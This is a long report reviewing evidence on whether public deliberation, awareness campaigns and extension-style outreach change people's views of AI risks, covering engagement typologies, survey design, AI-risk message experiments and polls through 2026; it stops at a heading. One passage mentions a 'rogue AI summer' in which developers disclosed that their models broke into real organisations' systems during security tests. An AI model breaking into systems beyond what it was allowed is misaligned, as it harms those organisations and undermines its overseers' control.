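# Does in-person public deliberation change how people think about AI risks?

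## Kinds of public engagement and how a change of mind is measured

Public engagement with technology covers the ways governments, researchers and campaign groups tell people about a new technology, ask for their views on it or give them a part in decisions about it. Much of the research comes from the arguments over genetically modified (GM) crops and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. In *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms*, Rowe and Frewer (2005) listed more than 100 named methods, from leaflets and telephone hotlines to citizens' juries, and noted that many of them had not been clearly defined.

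Organisers now hold public engagement events about artificial intelligence, as they have for other technologies. Most people hear about AI's risks from news stories, films and books, and some go to a lecture. Far fewer have joined a group that read balanced material, questioned experts and argued. The question is whether that kind of discussion changes how people think about AI risks, and whether it has to happen in person.

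It is hard to tell whether in-person deliberation changes how people think about AI risks because most people who attend events on the subject chose to come. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard lecture. Before the talk, the audience put the chance of AI causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5% on average, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers who answered a near-identical question in 2023. The slightly different wording and the gap of more than two years may explain part of the difference, but the audience was clearly not a cross-section of the public.

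### The range of AI risks

"AI risks" covers harms of very different sizes. Some are already familiar, such as biased loan decisions or job losses from automation. Catastrophic AI risk, the most severe kind, is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of control or harm on a comparable scale.

Many possible harms from AI fall between everyday problems and a catastrophe in the sense above. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey in which the median expert gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, the median was 70%. An event at that threshold would be a disaster but fall far short of a catastrophe. Someone can worry a great deal about losing her job to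 AI and dismiss extinction as far-fetched, or the other way round, so a rise in "concern about AI" is nearly impossible to interpret unless the survey question names the harm.

### Four formats, and some cases that fit them badly

An awareness campaign sends one-way messages to a mass audience through news, advertising, film, books or social media. In extension-style outreach, local educators teach people through repeated personal contact, an approach modeled on agricultural advisory services, whose staff live near the farmers they advise. An open public debate invites anyone to attend meetings and fill in feedback forms. In deliberation, people discuss and weigh evidence and opposing arguments before they form a judgment, usually with balanced materials, experts to question and a facilitator.

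Organisers of deliberation usually convene a mini-public, a small group chosen to resemble the population. Citizens' juries and consensus conferences are mini-publics of roughly 10 to 25 people, and citizens' assemblies are larger ones, usually with 40 or more. All three end in written recommendations. A deliberative poll is a mini-public of hundreds of people who answer the same survey before and after deliberating and do not have to agree on anything.

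| Format | Who takes part | Does talk run both ways? | Do people hear opposing arguments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness campaign | Anyone the message reaches | No | Only if the sender includes them |
| Extension-style outreach | People in the educator's area | Yes, between educator and learner | Depends on the educator |
| Open public debate | Whoever decides to come or write in | Yes, often briefly | Only if both sides turn up |
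| Deliberation in a mini-public | People chosen to resemble the population | Yes, among participants and with experts | Yes, by design |

Rowe and Frewer's own scheme overlaps with this one. They sort methods by whether information flows from sponsor to public (communication), from public to sponsor (consultation), or both ways, with some dialogue (participation). They also separate methods in which the organiser controls who takes part from those in which people select themselves. Their scheme has a column for the facilitator too, because groups left alone tend to settle for the first answer that nobody strongly objects to, and a facilitator can push them to consider better ones. It has no column for whether participants hear the other side, which may be the feature that matters most for a contested technology.

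Real events often fit more than one category. Rowe and Frewer class a public meeting with a question session as communication, because the audience's questions usually change little of what the sponsor tells them. That seems right for a lecture with questions, which is open to the public like a debate but passes information mostly one way, like a campaign. A moderator who presses the speaker with objections brings the event somewhat closer to deliberation, though the audience is still watching other people weigh the arguments.

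A protest meeting is not deliberation if people who would argue the other side are absent, however long the participants talk with one another. Open meetings can also become one-sided without anyone intending it. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) reports that people at the main meetings of Britain's 2003 GM debate complained that they could not have a proper argument because most of those present opposed GM food.

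You can learn almost nothing about an event from the label "library workshop". Rowe and Frewer left workshops out of their classification because some are open and others invitation-only, and some have facilitators and others do not. A librarian who runs monthly sessions for the same neighbours is doing extension-style outreach. If she hands out balanced readings and the neighbours argue the matter through, they are deliberating, because deliberation is defined by how people discuss an issue. They are still not a mini-public, which is defined by how its participants are chosen, because they volunteered.

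This report counts a video discussion with balanced materials, experts and a facilitator as deliberation, because evidence, rather than the definition, should settle whether meeting in person adds anything. Every participation method in Rowe and Frewer's classification takes place face to face, and they suggest that, other things being equal, meeting in person loses less information because people can see each other's gestures and expressions. That was a hypothesis, and video conveys some of the cues that a telephone call doesn't. *Creating informed public opinion* (Cobb, 2011) studied an American consensus conference that combined the two formats, with face-to-face meetings at the start and end and nine two-hour online sessions in between.

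### Six things that can change

"Changing someone's mind" about a risk can mean at least six things.

- Awareness: whether she has heard of the risk at all.
- Factual knowledge: whether she can answer questions about it correctly.
- Risk perception: how likely, or how bad, she thinks the harm is.
- Confidence: how sure she is of her own answers.
- Salience: how important she thinks the issue is compared with others.
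- Policy preference: what she wants governments or companies to do.

Knowledge and confidence can change by different amounts during public deliberation. In March 2008, the National Citizens' Technology Forum brought together groups of 9 to 15 Americans in six cities to spend a month considering the use of nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. Participants answered six factual questions before and after, and the average number of right answers rose from 3.97 to 5.27. Cobb then rescored the quiz on a scale from −6 to 12, giving extra credit for a confident right answer, nothing for a lucky guess and −1 for a confident wrong answer. The average rose from 3.72 to 8.96. The plain score had risen by about a third while the confidence-weighted score had more than doubled, so much of the change was in how sure people were of things they already half knew.

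Opinions changed as well. The share of participants with no opinion on whether the risks of nanotechnology for human enhancement outweighed the benefits fell from 55% to 3%. The share who saw more risk than benefit rose from 6% to 28%, and the share who saw more benefit than risk rose from 23% to 46%. Cobb found that participants' knowledge scores explained neither their opinions nor the changes in them. The choice of quiz questions, which included what a "transhumanist" is, may be one reason. Cobb suggests that the facts the quiz covered may have had no logical bearing on the opinions. The quiz results alone would not have shown which way people were leaning.

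Confidence can also rise without knowledge to support it. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* compared how well people in the UK thought they understood science with how well they did on a test. The two were moderately correlated (0.47), but the data also suggested a fairly rare group who scored low yet rated their own understanding highly. Greater confidence after an event is therefore an improvement only if people have also become more accurate.

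Salience, meaning how highly a person ranks an issue against others, is the outcome that surveys most often miss. In a July 2023 poll that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A voter can agree with that and still rank AI below prices, health care and many other concerns when deciding how to vote. Measuring salience requires a question that makes voters choose among issues.

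How worried people are about AI also doesn't directly show which policies they prefer. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) modelled the links between beliefs in a nationally representative German survey from 2023. It found that people who focus on AI's risks and people who focus on its opportunities organize their views differently, one group along more ideological lines and the other along more technocratic ones. The same new fact about AI might well change the two groups' views on regulation by different amounts.

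### The deficit model

For decades, many scientists and officials assumed that knowledge, one of the six outcomes, drove the rest. They reasoned that people opposed a technology because they did not understand it, so teaching them the facts would end the opposition. Critics named this the deficit model. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) traces the model's first support to research programmes of the 1980s, which showed that Europeans and Americans knew little textbook science. At the time, scientists and governments feared that public scepticism would cost them research money.

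The model has some empirical support. Allum and colleagues (2008) pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more science were a little more favourable to science in general, after allowing for age, sex and education. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, looked for the same link among 149,014 people in 144 countries and found it in every country except Morocco. The link was small. After adjustment for people's circumstances and their countries', someone one standard deviation higher on science literacy was about 0.16 of a standard deviation more positive about science, compared with 0.14 in the 2008 analysis. The literacy scale was crude, with only three items, one of which was whether the person had ever heard of a vaccine, and a better scale might find a stronger link. But there is no evidence in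 either study that knowledge accounts for most of what people think.

Knowledge predicts attitudes even less reliably when the subject is one contested technology instead of science as a whole. Allum and colleagues cite British research in which knowledge was associated with favourable views of science in general but unfavourable views of research on human embryos. Another study found the best-informed people at both extremes of opinion on agricultural biotechnology, which suggests that knowledge can strengthen a view without determining its direction. Sturgis and colleagues cite work on biofuels in which people who knew more about the science saw more risk. The field has roughly settled on the view described in *Beyond deficit and coexistence*, that knowledge is a modest but consistent predictor of favourable attitudes, but that the relationship often weakens, or even reverses, when the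 issue is contentious.

Another objection, made by Rowe and colleagues, is that when the science is uncertain, decisions rest partly on experts' values, which are no more valid than anyone else's. On this view, some public opposition is a disagreement about what matters, and explaining the facts does not address it. People may also distrust the institution that offers the facts. Partly for these reasons, officials who had blamed public opposition on a lack of knowledge came to worry about a lack of trust.

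*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes a growing body of work based on the idea that AI literacy, meaning the skills to use AI and judge it critically, lets people gain the benefits of AI while limiting its risks. That may be true of how people use AI, but it is much less clear whether literacy makes them less worried about it. *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (2026) found no relationship between people's AI literacy and how risky they thought AI decisions in medicine were, possibly because learning alerts some people to dangers and makes others overconfident. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier studies, calls the evidence on literacy nuanced, but finds that people with practical experience of an AI application generally have a better opinion of it.

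Nearly all of this evidence compares people who know more with people who know less at a single moment, so it can't show whether knowledge changed their views. People who already like a technology may read more about it. To learn whether information or discussion changes people's minds, researchers have to question the same people before and after.

### Before, after, and compared with whom

In a before-and-after survey, participants answer the same questions at the start and end of an event. This design cannot show on its own that the event caused the change. Cobb, who used it in his study, warns that his participants may also have changed because they were expecting the conference or because they talked to friends about it between sessions. News alone can shift opinion on AI within a month.

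Researchers can separate the effect of deliberation from other influences by giving the same surveys to a control group of comparable people who don't take part. They then subtract the control group's change from the participants' change, a calculation known as difference-in-differences. In an invented example, 200 people spend a weekend deliberating about AI and 200 similar people do not. Support for compulsory safety tests on advanced AI rises from 48% to 60% among the participants. It also rises from 47% to 52% in the control group, perhaps because of a news story or because the first survey set people thinking. The estimated effect of deliberation is therefore 12 minus 5, or 7 percentage points.

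difference-in-differences = (60 − 48) − (52 − 47) = 12 − 5 = 7 points

Without the control group, the organiser would have reported a 12-point effect. The 7-point estimate is correct only if the participants, like the control group, would have moved 5 points had they stayed at home.

It also hides how many people changed their answers. Suppose that 40 of the 200 participants switched towards the tests and 16 switched away. The gross change is 56 people, or 28% of the group. The net change, after opposite moves cancel out, is 24 people, or 12 points. If 26 people in the control group switched one way and 16 the other, about a fifth of them changed their answer without attending anything. Gross change therefore includes a lot of ordinary wavering, and an organiser who reports that a quarter of participants changed their minds may be describing mostly that. Cobb reports net change because equal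 numbers moving in opposite directions don't change a democratic decision. In this invented example, with 200 people in each group, the margin of error on the 7-point difference between the groups' net changes is between 9 and 10 points either way, so the true effect could be zero. With 1,000 in each group, the margin falls to about 4 points.

People who volunteer for a weekend of deliberation may be more willing than others to change their minds. This self-selection can distort the comparison even when the control group looks similar. Randomly assigning volunteers to attend or serve as controls solves this problem, but the volunteers may still not represent the wider public. For example, more than 350 people applied to the American nanotechnology forum, but only 11 were Republicans, and the organisers tried and failed to recruit more.

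Drop-out can also skew the sample. Of the 89 people the forum selected, Cobb could compare at most 73 before and after; at the Harvard lecture the figure was 89 out of about 180. If people who found an event tedious or unconvincing leave before the second survey, the event looks more effective than it was. But the people missing from Cobb's comparison were mostly white and disproportionately rich and highly educated, so the remaining group was more like the country's population than the original group was.

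Finally, participants can usually guess which answer the organiser would like. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard an argument that AI threatens humanity may have felt pressure to report a higher risk, and that anonymous polling reduces this pressure without removing it. A control group does not help much either, because its members do not face the same pressure. Questionnaires can also influence participants by raising issues they had not considered. Rowe and colleagues limited this by handing theirs out at the end of each event, but that is not possible in a study that needs answers from before the event.

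## What mass-media awareness campaigns change, and what they have done for AI risk

An awareness campaign reaches far more people than a discussion group can, but it usually affects each person much less. Its effect on national opinion is roughly the share of people it reaches multiplied by how much it changes their views. If one adult in ten watches a documentary that raises concern among its viewers by 10 percentage points, national concern rises by 1 point, which is too small a change for an ordinary opinion poll to detect.

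Some people first learn of a risk from a campaign. Others already knew about it but come to see it as more pressing, because people tend to rank an issue higher among the country's problems when the news covers it more. Researchers call this agenda-setting, and it can happen without changing anyone's opinion on the issue itself. Framing is the choice of which side of an issue to show. A campaigner can present the same AI system as a threat to jobs, to children or to the human race, and someone may worry about it under one description but not another. These effects tend to fade as people forget the message and hear others, so a survey taken an hour after an advertisement will usually find a larger effect than one taken a month later.

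### Why health campaigns do better than election campaigns

Some of the longest-running research on campaigns concerns health. In *U.S. health campaign effectiveness*, Snyder and Hamilton (2000) pooled 48 American campaigns and found an average correlation of 0.09 between a campaign and the behaviour it promoted, where 0 is no link and 1 is a perfect one. They translate this as roughly 9% more people doing the recommended thing after the campaign than before. In later pooled figures for American campaigns, the correlation is 0.15 for wearing a seat belt and 0.13 for oral health, but only 0.05 for smoking and 0.04 for breast and cervical cancer screening. Campaigns that came with enforcement did better than those without it.

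Seat belts are close to an ideal case for a campaign. Few drivers believe that a belt makes them less safe, buckling it takes a second, and the police may fine those who don't. Smokers mostly know that smoking is bad for them too, but they are addicted, and tobacco companies spent decades advertising cigarettes. In a 2010 review for *The Lancet*, Melanie Wakefield and colleagues concluded that campaigns can change health behaviour across large populations, and that they work best when the services people need are available and public policy supports the same change. They named addiction and competing marketing among the reasons gains often don't last. Other reviews, summarised in *Proactive prevention*, found moderate to strong evidence of benefit for tobacco, physical activity and nutrition, and none for alcohol, obesity or mental health.

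Health campaigns can also fail when they contradict settled beliefs. *Effective approaches to public engagement with global health topics* cites a review in which 26 of 32 studies of campaigns on child survival reported some change in behaviour. But in one of the most rigorous trials, radio stations in Burkina Faso broadcast health messages heavily for 20 months, and the researchers found little evidence that people behaved differently, perhaps because the messages went against strong community beliefs and practices.

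Election campaigns try to change a preference that many people already hold, and they mostly fail. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments on American campaigns with nine new studies. Most randomly assigned voters or precincts to receive mail, phone calls, doorstep visits or advertising. In general elections, contact within two months of polling day had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. Their best guess is that such contact wins over about one voter in 800, and they think the evidence allows for one in 175 at most.

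The exceptions are more relevant to AI than the average is. Campaigns that contacted voters long before a general election and surveyed them straight away gained about 3 points, leaving out one study with unusual results. Only two studies had checked whether such gains lasted, and in both the gains had shrunk. Campaigns also persuaded people in party primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where party labels don't guide voters. Kalla and Broockman think that persuasion works while people lack a party to follow or have not yet heard the competing arguments. By the end of a general election, voters have already taken in the information they care about, so further campaigning doesn't persuade them.

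In that respect, AI policy still looks more like a ballot measure than a presidential race. In a September 2026 AP-NORC Center poll, 23% of American adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). If Kalla and Broockman's explanation applies to policies as well as candidates, messages about AI can still persuade people, but will become much less persuasive once the parties take opposite sides.

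Kalla and Broockman's own studies also offer evidence on whether talking to people in person is enough to change their views. Canvassers from a national organisation knocked on doors, asked voters which issue mattered most to their families, and then talked about the candidates' records on it. In the randomised studies, other voters got a placebo conversation. The organisation measured opinions in online surveys that included dozens of other questions, so that voters would be less likely to connect the surveys with the visit and give the answers the canvasser wanted. Nearly all the studies found no effect on the vote. These conversations were face to face, but they were short and voters heard only one side's script, so they did not involve deliberation.

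The comparison between health and election campaigns is rough, because the health studies measure what people do and the election studies measure whom they choose. A plausible reason for the gap is that health campaigns usually ask people to act on something they already accept, such as the value of seat belts, and face little opposing advertising. A campaign on a contested question asks people to revise a judgement that may be tied to their values or party, while opponents tell them the reverse.

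### Films about catastrophe and information about GM food

A single film can reach more people than most campaigns do. The usual precedent is *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas that some 100 million Americans watched on 20 November 1983. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which argues for mobilising the public on AI, lists *The Day After* with documentaries such as *An Inconvenient Truth* and *Blackfish* among the films that raised an issue's salience.

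The effect of *The Day After* is harder to show than the size of its audience. An audience that large leaves fewer people for a comparison, and those who skipped a heavily publicised film about nuclear war probably differed from those who watched. NATO was also about to deploy new nuclear missiles in Western Europe that same week, after large protests, so any rise in worry about nuclear war that winter could have had several causes. Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that the film is a good model for AI. In 1983 people knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and millions of adults remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, so viewers could connect the film to something real.

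Anthony Leiserowitz's national survey compared Americans who had seen *The Day After Tomorrow*, the 2004 film in which climate change sets off a sudden ice age, with those who had not. Viewers were more worried about global warming, thought severe effects more likely and gave the issue a higher political priority. They may have been more worried to begin with. But even if the film caused the whole difference, it could not have changed national opinion much, because only about a tenth of adults had seen it.

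Information had even less effect on opinions of GM food, which Europeans had already argued over for years. In an experiment published in 2003 by Lynn Frewer, Joachim Scholderer and Lone Bredahl, consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and Britain received information about GM food attributed to different sources. Their opinions hardly changed. A trusted source didn't help much either, because people seemed to judge the source by their existing opinion of GM food. An experiment on nanotechnology by Dan Kahan and colleagues, discussed below with the evidence on small groups, found that the same facts can push people with different values further apart.

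One reason to expect messages about AI risk to do better is that most people had heard far less about the subject when researchers began testing them.

### Experiments with AI risk messages

Films about AI disasters appeared decades before anyone campaigned widely about AI risks, but they didn't lead most people to name AI among the most serious dangers. In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of human extinction risk, asked people to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. More than 90% mentioned neither AI nor robots. Many must have seen *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, but they evidently treated them as entertainment.

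The group then tested whether news could do what films had not. In the Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, 500 American and Dutch adults each read an article or watched a video about AI as a threat to humanity, such as a CNN clip on Stephen Hawking's warning or a short Vox explainer. They answered the same questions just before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The videos had a larger effect than the articles.

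There was no control group, and the purpose of the survey was easy to guess. One of the two measures was also biased upward. The group counted a participant as more aware if AI entered her list of three dangers or moved up it, and recorded no effect if AI stayed where it was. By that rule, an average of 40% of participants became more aware, ranging from 26% to 64% across the surveys. But the group had no category for participants who moved AI down the list or dropped it, so random changes in people's answers could only raise the total.

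In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more news items on 350 Americans, 50 for each. *The Economist* raised awareness among 52% of the people who saw it, and two Fox News items among about 30%. Participants also trusted *The Economist* more, so the Observatory suggests that reputable outlets persuade better. That may be right, but with 50 people in each group, the 22-point gap has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, and it compares the best and worst of seven items. One of the Fox items, a video, raised the average estimate of extinction risk by around 8 points, about as much as *The Economist* did.

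An even weaker method is to ask people afterwards whether they have changed. In a pilot by Wilson, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risk, and 79% then reported that they were more concerned. They may have been, but people tend to be polite about something they have just read, and they have no earlier answer to be consistent with.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test so far. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. Each treatment group read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read that AI could destroy humanity, another read about present harms such as bias, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing.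 Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the damage AI already does, and found little evidence for it. On a rating from 1 to 5 of whether AI could cause present harms, people who read the extinction headlines scored 0.18 higher than the control group in the first study and 0.12 higher in the third, though the 0.12 difference could be due to chance. The only sign of distraction came in the second study, where the extinction group rated the impact of present harms 0.42 lower on a 10-point scale. That difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses, and it did not reappear among the 4,800 people in the third study.

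The extinction headlines did raise concern about extinction slightly. Readers rated AI's potential to cause catastrophe 0.28 higher than the control group on the 5-point scale in the first study and 0.25 higher in the third. On a 10-point version of the question, the gap was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after the same correction for multiple tests. The question was also vague. It covered both how likely AI was to cause a problem and whether AI was capable of causing it, so someone could give a high rating because she thought a catastrophe was possible in principle. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this and added separate questions about likelihood and impact in the later studies, but the effect that remained significant was on the vague question.

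The experiments' result is about individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open whether extinction warnings shift funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Ministers and foundations have limited budgets, so money they spend on extinction risk can't also go to present harms.

Raising concern is also different from getting people to act. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last overall and ranked last or second-last in most groups, though it ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

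Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons. People push away reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage poorly with dangers that have no link to their own lives. The third reason seems the most convincing, and it fits their search data. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the open letters and the first international AI summit in 2023, but searches for "AI regulation" rose in late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

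Their test only compares messages with one another. One theme has to come last in a forced choice, even if people find all six alarming, and nobody measured what respondents believed before or afterwards. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Hoes and Gilardi, whose readers became somewhat more concerned about catastrophe. Warnings of extinction may well shift people's estimates of the risk a little but still be a poor way to get them to sign a petition.

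Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Trippenbach and colleagues predict that most people will notice a message this bold and then dismiss it, but they did not test the book. The closest evidence comes from April 2023, when the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven items, including a *Time* article in which Yudkowsky made much the same argument. Its readers' average estimate of extinction risk rose by 11 points, the largest rise for any item, compared with about 4 points for another *Time* article on the subject. So the 50 paid readers of Yudkowsky's article did not dismiss its blunt message, at least in the first few minutes. The Harvard lecture described above was about the same book, but its audience was already worried before the lecture began.

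Participants did not hear the other side in any of these tests. The research group AI Impacts added counterarguments in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, and a reader commented that they had dramatically reversed the direction of the effect. The same reader suggested that future surveys follow each counterargument with a reply, which might cancel it out or flip the result again. The reversal makes it hard to predict lasting opinion from one-sided messages, because people will hear the counterarguments sooner or later. It is also a reason to study deliberation, in which people hear the counterarguments and the replies together.

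### What the polls show since 2022

Polls can't isolate the effect of a message, but they show whether opinion has moved more than campaigns alone could explain. The table below lists questions asked of Americans more than once, from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), Gallup (2026) and the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

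| What people said | Pollster | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center | 38% (December 2022) | 52% (June 2026) |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | Pew Research Center | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete (employed adults) | Quinnipiac University Poll | 24% (May 2023) | 30% (March 2026) |
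| Named AI, unprompted, as a likely cause of human extinction | Existential Risk Observatory | 7% (December 2022) | 34% (2026) |
| Named computers or technology as the country's most important problem | Gallup | Under 1% (January 2026) | Under 1% (July 2026) |

Pew's measure of general concern about AI rose 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. But young adults have continued to grow more concerned, particularly about jobs, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). Among workers of all ages, the share who fear that technology could make their job obsolete rose 7 points in a year to 27%, according to *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026).

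Awareness of extinction risk has followed a different path. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share who named AI as a possible cause of human extinction rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023 and 15% a year later, then to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey. Each sample was about 300 people from an online panel, so the latest 10-point rise has a margin of error of about 7 points. The group itself puts little weight on 34% as an estimate of overall awareness, but the upward trend is fairly clear.

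When pollsters ask directly about extinction, the answers depend heavily on the wording. In September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A few months earlier, only 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, in a poll described in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). When YouGov asked in 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41% were concerned.

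YouGov also asks a question that mentions AI explicitly, and concern has fallen as well as risen. In 2023, 46% of the 20,810 adults YouGov surveyed were concerned that AI would end the human race. The share was 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs, and YouGov found it rising again during 2025. Concern should not have fallen between 2023 and 2024 if the effects of three years of warnings had simply accumulated.

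Support for regulation is already high, so campaigns have little room to raise it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of adults in the AP-NORC poll held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People are less sure that the government can do this. A Fox News poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that confidence in federal regulation of AI fell from 39% in 2023 to 36% in January 2026.

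AI's salience has barely moved. Gallup asked Americans every month from January to July 2026 to name the country's most important problem, and never more than 1% gave an answer it classed as computers or technology. This understates the concern a little, because some people who fear for their jobs because of AI will have answered "unemployment". In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but still left AI out of their top two. These voters may still care about the risk, contrary to Jain's title, and rank other problems above it. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities just before the November 2026 midterm elections.

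When AI does come up in an election campaign, it tends to be through another issue. Ortutay and Sanders note that the data centres behind AI had become prominent in major races by October 2026. In a poll that RealClearPolling describes, 29% of respondents named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% named job losses. This fits Trippenbach and colleagues' advice to talk about harms close to home, though people can notice higher electricity bills without any campaign.

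### Campaigns or events?

The jump in concern in Pew's surveys came in the eight months after ChatGPT appeared. The first big public warnings came in the same months, including an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause and a one-sentence statement in May that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Pew's figures can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of the warnings. The Existential Risk Observatory's figures help a little, because its April 2023 survey came before the May statement. Awareness had already risen by 5 points by then. It rose by another 3 over the following year, which included the statement, but that increase is within the margin of error.

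The group attributes the early rise to heavy coverage of ChatGPT. It attributes the 2026 rise to faster progress in AI and to what it calls the "rogue AI summer", when developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. These are one observer's guesses, but they deserve some weight because an organisation that exists to raise awareness has an incentive to credit the warnings instead of events.

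The public also learns about events through the media. Almost nobody saw an AI model break into a company; people read about it in the news, often with a campaigner's comment. Years of warnings may also have taught people how to interpret such a story. The fair comparison is therefore between what advocates added and what journalists would have reported anyway. The events of 2026 also did not make every view of AI more negative. In September, 53% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

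Some rough arithmetic gives an upper limit for campaigns. In the Existential Risk Observatory's first experiment, 40% of people who saw a warning became more aware, and the group cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted. Suppose that a campaign got a fifth of American adults to read or watch a warning as attentively as paid participants did:

0.20 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points

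That would be a large part of the 10-point rise between December 2025 and the latest survey. But each number is likely too high. The 40% includes ordinary fluctuation in people's answers, as well as people who had already named AI and only moved it up their list. A fifth of adults is about 50 million people, twice the share that saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. Campaigns probably contributed closer to 1 point than to 4, though their contribution could grow if a film or book reached an audience as large as *The Day After*'s.

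Campaigners could replace this guesswork with measurement. They could advertise in randomly chosen towns or regions, as Kalla and Broockman's election studies did with voters, and some months later survey people there and elsewhere on many topics, including AI. News of a rogue model would reach both groups, so any difference between them would be due to the campaign.

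## Outreach through local educators and repeated contact

In agricultural extension, a paid adviser called an extension agent works in one district and visits the same farmers season after season. This reaches far fewer people than an awareness campaign. Governments have used the method for more than a century to persuade people to try things they doubted, and economists have tested versions of it in dozens of randomised trials. The evidence from farming is relevant to AI education because proposals for libraries or colleges to teach the public through local staff rely on a similar method.

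### How extension works

Suppose an agency wants farmers to spread lime on acid soil. An agent learns the method from specialists, then helps a willing farmer lime only half of a field. Neighbours walk past it all season. At harvest the agent invites them to compare the two halves, and she returns the next year to answer questions and correct mistakes. If the lime has worked, the farmers who came tell others she will never visit.

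That last step matters because there are too few agents. *Realizing the potential of digital development* (Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach, 2019) reports more than 1,000 farmers per agent in many countries. In India, only 6% of farmers reported receiving any advice from an agent in the past year, and 70% distrusted what agents recommended.

The American extension system grew out of a trial on one farm. In 1903 Seaman Knapp, who worked for the US Department of Agriculture, persuaded a farmer near Terrell, Texas, to try his methods, and local businessmen promised to cover any loss. The farmer made money, and the department repeated the arrangement across the South. In 1914 Congress created the Cooperative Extension Service, through which state universities employ agents in counties across the country. Knapp thought that a farmer might doubt what he heard and even what he saw, but not what he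 had done himself. When the sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross interviewed Iowa farmers about hybrid maize in the early 1940s, they found that many had first heard of the seed from salesmen, but that neighbours had done more to convince them.

In the 1970s the World Bank began lending governments money for a stricter version called training-and-visit. Specialists trained agents every fortnight, and the agents visited selected "contact farmers" on a fixed timetable with a few messages suited to that point in the season. The contact farmers were supposed to pass these on. Most governments gave up the system in the 1990s, partly because they couldn't afford so many agents once the loans ended.

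Farmer field schools, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization started in Indonesia in 1989, rely much less on telling farmers what to do. Rice farmers there were spraying so much insecticide that they killed the spiders and insects that ate the pests. In a field school, about 25 farmers meet every week for a growing season, count the pests and their predators in a test plot, argue about whether to spray, and see what happens. A facilitator asks questions and mostly avoids lecturing. This comes closer to deliberation than anything else in agricultural extension, although the farmers can settle their argument by seeing how the crop does.

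### What field schools achieved

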